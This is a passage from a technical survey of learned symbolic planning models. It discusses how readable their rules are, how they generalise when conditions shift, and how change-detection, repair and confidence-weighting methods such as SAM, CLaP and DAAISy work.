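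People who know a domain have found errors by reading learned rules. In an aeroplane domain, refuelling should set the fuel level to the tank's capacity. Mordoch and colleagues found that PlanMiner had learned to add the capacity to the current level, so refuelling a half-full plane would leave it with one and a half tanks of fuel. The learned model had a perfect score for true-or-false facts. Its numeric error score was bad enough to reveal a serious problem, but the specific mistake was visible only in the rule, not in the scores.

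Correct rules can be hard to read, though. In the farm domain, moving workers requires at least one worker at the first farm. From three examples, N-SAM* expressed this partly as

0.1 × (2 − workers) + 0.99 × (1 − cost) ≤ 0.1.

If the cost so far is 1, this does mean at least one worker, but few people would see that at a glance.

Rules with invented symbols are even harder to check. *STRIPS-WM*'s model for setting a dinner table has 35 predicates, named `b0` to `b34`, and the same name means something different in another task. The published rules have descriptive action names, but the researchers added these afterwards. To find out what `b17` means, a person would have to compare images in which it is true with images in which it is false.

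Familiar names can also mislead people who check a learned model. In the standard version of a domain about trucks and drivers, `empty` means that a truck has no driver, and a truck without a driver cannot drive anyway. The safe learner's extra precondition that a truck be "not empty" before it drives is therefore probably harmless, although Mordoch and colleagues list it as a mistake that stops empty trucks from driving.

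In all these examples, the readers were researchers who could consult the true rules. A better test would give faulty rules to people who know the domain but have never seen the correct model, and count how many faults they find and how many correct lines they reject. It would also need a comparison group that only watches the model's plans run in a simulator, since seeing a truck load a package that is in another building might reveal the missing precondition just as quickly as reading the rules.

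## Does a learned model still hold when conditions change?

A learned model usually holds for new tasks and more objects, as long as the agent still recognises the facts correctly. It may fail when things look different, when a hidden fact starts to matter, or when the rules change. The table shows what happens in the truck domain to SAM's guarantees that every plan works and that the planner finds a plan for most solvable problems.

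| What changes | Example | Does every plan work? | Do most problems get a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and starting states | Packages start at the yard instead of the depot | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Number of objects | Thirty packages instead of two | Yes, if the rules don't depend on the number | Guaranteed only if the training problems came from a source that includes such large ones |
| Appearance | The trucks have a new colour | Only if the camera system still recognises them | Only if the camera system still recognises them |
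| A fact the sensors never showed | A truck runs out of fuel for the first time | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The rules | Loading now works only at open places | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

### New tasks and more objects

The sample bound by Juba and colleagues covers only new problems from the same source as the traces. If packages start at the yard instead of the depot, any plan the planner finds will still work, but the planner may not find one.

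If the mix of problems changes only mildly, the share that the model can't solve stays limited. Suppose SAM's model yields no plan for 5% of the old problems, and no kind of problem becomes more than three times as common. Then at most 15% of the new problems lack a plan. There is no such limit if the company starts making a kind of delivery it has never made.

Explicit rules can also give correct answers for states far outside the range of any recorded data. Schwoebel and colleagues tested their code world models on such states, along with a neural network trained on 10,000 transitions. The programs gave the correct answer every time, and the network never did. The programs had an advantage, however, because a language model had written them from a description of the rules, while the network had only examples.

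As with the ten-package limit, larger problems can involve rules that don't come up in smaller ones. If a loading bay has room for only one truck, recordings with a single truck will never show this. SAM also cannot represent the precondition "no other truck is here", because the other truck is not a parameter of the action, so its plans for five trucks may fail.

More objects also mean more facts to recognise. If errors were independent, the Blocksworld image network described earlier would get all 36 facts about five blocks right in about 45% of images. Ten blocks have 121 facts, and a network with the same accuracy per fact would get them all right in about 7% of images.

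### New appearances

Changes in appearance that don't affect any action can still make a plan fail. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that the share of successful plans dropped sharply for most of the neural world models tested under mild changes to colour, shape, size and background. In a block-pushing task, prediction error rose as conditions became less familiar, but successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors, so a small error was not a reliable sign that a plan would work.

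These networks do not use symbols, but a network that recognises symbols in images can have the same weakness. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, trained a simple classifier to recognise 13 types of object in a game modelled on Angry Birds. It made no mistakes on familiar types. Their system, HYDRA, reports an object as new if the classifier is less than 65% confident about its type. This worked for other new objects, but the classifier mistook a new orange bird for the familiar red one. The agent could still play the game, but in a warehouse, a similar mistake about a new kind of truck could make every plan that uses the truck fail.

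### Facts the sensors never showed

SAM's caution covers only preconditions that its predicates can describe. It could keep "lights on" as a precondition for loading because it had a predicate for the lights. If every recorded truck had fuel but no predicate describes fuel, SAM cannot keep fuel as a precondition. Its plans work until a truck runs out. To the agent, this looks like a change in the rules, because an action that always worked in a certain state now fails.

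An agent can try to guess what its model is missing. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, do this for household robots. If someone asks for a plate and the robot's model contains none, a language model may generate the hypothesis that there is one in the fridge. The system records whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown, along with what the robot must do to check it, such as stand at the open fridge. The planner then includes the check in the plan.

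Xiao and colleagues warn that a system that treats such guesses as facts can fail silently, carrying out the whole plan despite being wrong about an object or an effect. Their own system treats a hypothesis as true if no way to check it is provided. It also looks for gaps between the goal and the information the robot has, so it would be unlikely to generate a hypothesis about fuel before a truck had stopped.

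### When the rules change

The conclusions that still hold after a rule change depend on whether the rules became looser or stricter. If the change only removes preconditions, SAM's plans still work, because the learned preconditions include all the old ones and therefore all that remain. If the change only adds preconditions, SAM's plans may fail, but a complete model like VSLAM's still permits everything that is possible, so when it yields no plan, the task is still impossible. If an action's effects change, neither kind of model is reliable.

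More data does not help if the learner mixes recordings from before and after a change. Suppose trucks used to load at closed places, but since Monday they can load only at open ones. Given recordings from both periods, SAM removes open(x) from the preconditions because the old recordings include successful loadings at closed places. The resulting model still allows those loadings, so it is unsafe however many new recordings are added. VSLAM, which also uses failed actions, would detect the problem if loading had worked in a state last week and failed in the same state this week, because no model would fit both examples.

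### Noticing a change

An agent can detect a change by comparing what it observes with what its model predicts. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, add up the differences over a whole plan:

C = Σ γ^i · ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖,

where i counts the steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, to limit the effect of sensor noise. If C exceeds a threshold, the agent concludes that its model is out of date. A low threshold causes false alarms, while a high one misses real changes.

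HYDRA can also monitor whether its actions earn the expected reward. Mohan and colleagues measured how well this check separates changed games from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but 0.54 for the new orange bird and 0.53 for a storm that pushed birds off course.

A controller can detect that conditions have changed and still perform poorly if it keeps planning with its old model. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that makes a new plan whenever the outcome of a push differs too much from the prediction. As the researchers changed the physics, replanning rose from 10% of eligible steps to 56% at the largest of the mild changes. The new plans did not recover the lost performance, because they came from the same outdated model. A planner with an exact simulator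 would have recovered most of it.

Some changes never produce a wrong prediction. An agent that plans with its own model soon notices when a rule becomes stricter, because its plans fail, but it may never notice when a rule becomes looser, as in the earlier crane example. The reverse is true for someone watching another agent. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) point out that a new ability is visible as soon as the agent uses it, but successful runs give no direct evidence that an ability has been lost.

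One example is a rover that used to collect rock samples with a half-full battery but needs a full one after an update. Recordings of successful sampling with a full battery fit both the old rule and the new one. But if the rover always uses the shortest plan that reaches its goal, and the old model gives a shorter plan than the one the rover used, some step of that shorter plan must no longer work as before.

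### Repairing one rule

Suppose the truck domain also has a predicate staffed(place). The depot is open and staffed, the shop is open but unstaffed, and the yard is closed and unstaffed. Trucks used to load at all three, so the learned rule for load requires only at(p, x) and at(t, x). Since Monday, loading has worked only at open places. The agent does not know this, and it has a truck and a package at the yard.

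1. **Predict.** The planner proposes load(package1, truck1, yard). According to the learned rule, in(package1, truck1) will become true and at(package1, yard) false.
2. **Compare.** Neither fact changes. The agent tries again in case the package slipped, with the same result. If loading fails by chance 2% of the time, two independent failures in a row have a probability of only 0.04%.
3. **List the suspects.** The truck and the package were both in place, so the old preconditions held. The new rule may require open(x), staffed(x) or both.
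4. **Choose a test.** Loading at the shop will work only if the new rule requires open(x) alone.
5. **Test.** The agent drives to the shop and loads a package there successfully.
6. **Repair.** The agent adds open(x) to the preconditions of load and sets aside the old recordings of loading at closed places.

If the test had failed, the agent would have needed another test at a place that was closed but staffed. The repair also leaves the other rules unchanged, which saves time. But unloading may now require an open place too, and the agent has not tested this.

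*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) presents CLaP, a system that automates this kind of repair for actions with random results. CLaP compares every step with its model. When a step contradicts the model, CLaP flags the preconditions or effects involved and designs experiments to relearn only those.

Sometimes an action's possible results stay the same but their probabilities change. No single step then contradicts the model, so CLaP compares how often each result occurs with how often the model predicts it. It uses Pearson's chi-square test, which sums (observed − expected)² / expected over all the results. Suppose loading used to fail 10% of the time and has now failed 24 times in 120 attempts. The model predicts 12 failures and 108 successes, so the sum is 144/12 + 144/108 ≈ 13.3. A difference this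 large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000, so CLaP discards the old probabilities and estimates new ones. If there had been 100 failures in 1,000 earlier attempts, averaging over all attempts would raise the estimated failure rate only from 10% to 11%.

The data used to test a repair can also be out of date. Lymperopoulos and colleagues check CASSANDRA's repairs against separate transitions. If those transitions were recorded before the rules changed, the system may reject a correct repair.

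### How well repair works

Karia and colleagues tested CLaP on sequences of five tasks in each of four domains, allowing 100,000 simulator steps per task. Before each new task, they changed the preconditions or effects of one randomly chosen action. CLaP completed clearly more tasks than a version of QACE that relearned the whole model after every contradiction, except in a small domain with two actions. In the lift domain, the relearning version used up its steps on actions that did not matter for the task, so even an agent that learned by trial and error without a model did better.

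CLaP also reused its lifted rules to solve the third Blocksworld task without new learning, although the starting state and goal were different and one action had changed.

In a separate test, the agent chose between two levers. The first worked 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the researchers changed these figures to 10% and 90%. CLaP switched levers and reached its goal about 1,550 times in 2,000 steps. The relearning version never saw a result its model ruled out, so it kept pulling the first lever and reached the goal about 950 times. An agent that always pulled the better lever would average 1,700.

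Nayyar and colleagues' program, DAAISy, starts with an old model of an agent and ten recorded steps of the agent's new behaviour. It questions the agent only about the parts of the model that these steps cast doubt on. The table shows the average number of questions it asked when half of the slots (the places for facts in the rules) had changed. The middle column shows how many the earlier examiner, which starts from scratch, needed to reach the same accuracy.

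| Domain | Slots | Questions from scratch | Questions with DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

This saving means that DAAISy, unlike the earlier examiner, can miss changes that leave no sign in the ten steps. When every slot had changed, its accuracy was at least 50% in all six domains tested.

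When conditions change, models of physical systems often need new numbers rather than new preconditions. Mohan and colleagues tested agents on balancing a pole on a cart. When they made the cart ten times heavier, agents that planned with a handwritten model fell to about 40% of the full score, and neural networks trained by trial and error fell to about 20%. In Piotrowski and colleagues' simpler version of the task, an agent recovered in about 20 attempts by searching for better values of quantities such as mass and gravity.

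A repair can restore a model's performance without matching what actually changed. In both of their tests, Piotrowski and colleagues lengthened the pole and changed one other quantity. But of the two repairs they published as examples, one changes only the pole's length and the other changes only gravity. A model repaired in this way may fail again in a task where a longer pole and stronger gravity have different effects.

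These methods can only change parts of the model that already exist. If loading now depends on a permit and no predicate describes permits, neither CLaP nor DAAISy can represent the new rule. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) notes that editing preconditions and effects handles only changes that follow from the agent's existing knowledge, and it adds trial-and-error learning for the rest.

### How much to trust each rule

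After a failure, the agent in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) keeps every repair that fits the observations, rather than committing to one, and gives each a weight. It predicts the chance that an action will work by adding up the weights of the repairs that allow it.

In the example above, three repairs fit the failure at the yard: requiring open(x), requiring staffed(x) or requiring both. Suppose a language model suggests open(x). One of Hwang and Won's methods gives half the weight to the suggested repair and divides the other half equally among all the repairs that fit. Requiring open(x) then gets 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each. Loading works at the open but unstaffed shop only if open(x) is the right repair, so the chance of success there is 2/3. An agent that accepted the suggestion outright would treat success as certain.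 With these weights, the agent can work out whether it is cheaper to try the shop, pay for a test or use a reliable but expensive alternative.

On 24 simulated devices, the weighted method cost 2.14% less than committing to the language model's suggested repair. When the controller could also gather its own evidence from repeated work, the suggestion was less useful, and equal weights cost less than favouring it.

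In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), each rule gives the result of an action under a particular condition. An agent may use a rule only after enough separate episodes, objects and tests support it, with a minimum number of each set in advance. The event that first suggested the rule is not enough by itself, and a success that came from using the rule doesn't count as new evidence for it.

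When an observation contradicts a learned rule, the agent first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence is left, the agent stops using the rule but keeps the record, so later observations can restore the rule. Wang and colleagues report that this let an agent recover from unannounced rule changes in a small grid world. In a set of household tasks with fixed rules, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66% of the time with learned rules and 43% without them.

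In a theoretical paper, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) represent a changed environment as an intervention on a causal model, which describes which variables influence which others. The agent keeps probabilities for both the current state and which part of the model has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that a standard family of planning methods still applies.

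### Refusing to act

The most cautious response to the failed loading at the yard is to discard all earlier evidence about load. SAM would then permit no loading until someone demonstrated it. After one demonstration at the depot, which is open and staffed, the learned rule would require both open(x) and staffed(x). This is stricter than necessary, but safe if the rules do not change again.

Delgrange proposes foundation world models with this kind of caution built in. An agent would reuse these models and keep checking them against its environment. If a change in traffic reduced a delivery robot's safety margin, a verifier would reject risky changes to the robot's behaviour and direct the robot to collect more data. If a corridor were blocked, a language model would revise both the task description and the world model.

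The evidence for this proposal comes from earlier work on its separate parts, including ways to measure a learned model's error and to combine controllers that have each been checked. Another part is safe policy improvement, which accepts a new way of acting only if it is better under every model that plausibly fits the data. Delgrange acknowledges that existing safe policy improvement methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. Like SAM, these methods can also fail when the rules change, because the true model may no longer be among those that fit the old data.

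### What finite experience cannot rule out

An agent cannot rule out an untested exception, however much experience it has. Suppose it has loaded a thousand packages without a failure. The rule "loading works whenever the truck and the package are at the same place" fits all thousand cases, but so does the same rule with an exception for a combination of circumstances that has not yet occurred. These cases therefore give no reason to prefer either rule.

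*AnyGoal* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model fits its data perfectly but ignores the agent's actions. For example, if every loaded truck in the recordings drove from the depot to the shop, a model could predict that a loaded truck at the depot will be at the shop next, whatever the driver does. Such a model is useless for planning because a planner cannot use it to compare actions. *AnyGoal* recommends testing combinations of familiar actions and familiar situations that nobody has tried together.

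Even a model with no recent errors is provisional. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) studies an agent that revises its rules while it plays a dungeon game. The agent's prediction error fell to zero by step 20, but the paper describes the remaining rules as plausible ones "that have not been disproven".

An agent can draw firmer conclusions if it makes assumptions about the world:

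- **Determinism.** If an action always has the same result in the same state, one trial settles what it does there. Without this assumption, even 59 successes in a row only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 5%.
- **A fixed vocabulary.** If the given predicates include everything that matters, two situations with the same facts count as the same. A loading on Tuesday is then evidence about Wednesday. With 20 true-or-false facts, there are 1,048,576 situations to test instead of an unlimited number.
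- **A limit on the rules.** If the preconditions are a plain list of literals, the method of changing one fact at a time, described earlier, needs at most 20 trials after the first success. A weaker assumption is that no exception depends on more than three facts. There are then 9,120 combinations of three facts and their values to cover, and each trial covers 1,140 of them.

Experience can disprove these assumptions, as when VSLAM finds that no model fits its examples, but it cannot prove them. An agent could test all 1,048,576 situations that twenty true-or-false facts can describe and still miss an exception that depends on a twenty-first fact.

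All three also depend on the rules staying the same. Karia and colleagues' convergence proof, for instance, applies only to periods between changes. If a rule has a 1% chance of changing each day, it has about a 74% chance of remaining unchanged for 30 days, however thoroughly the agent tested it on the first day.
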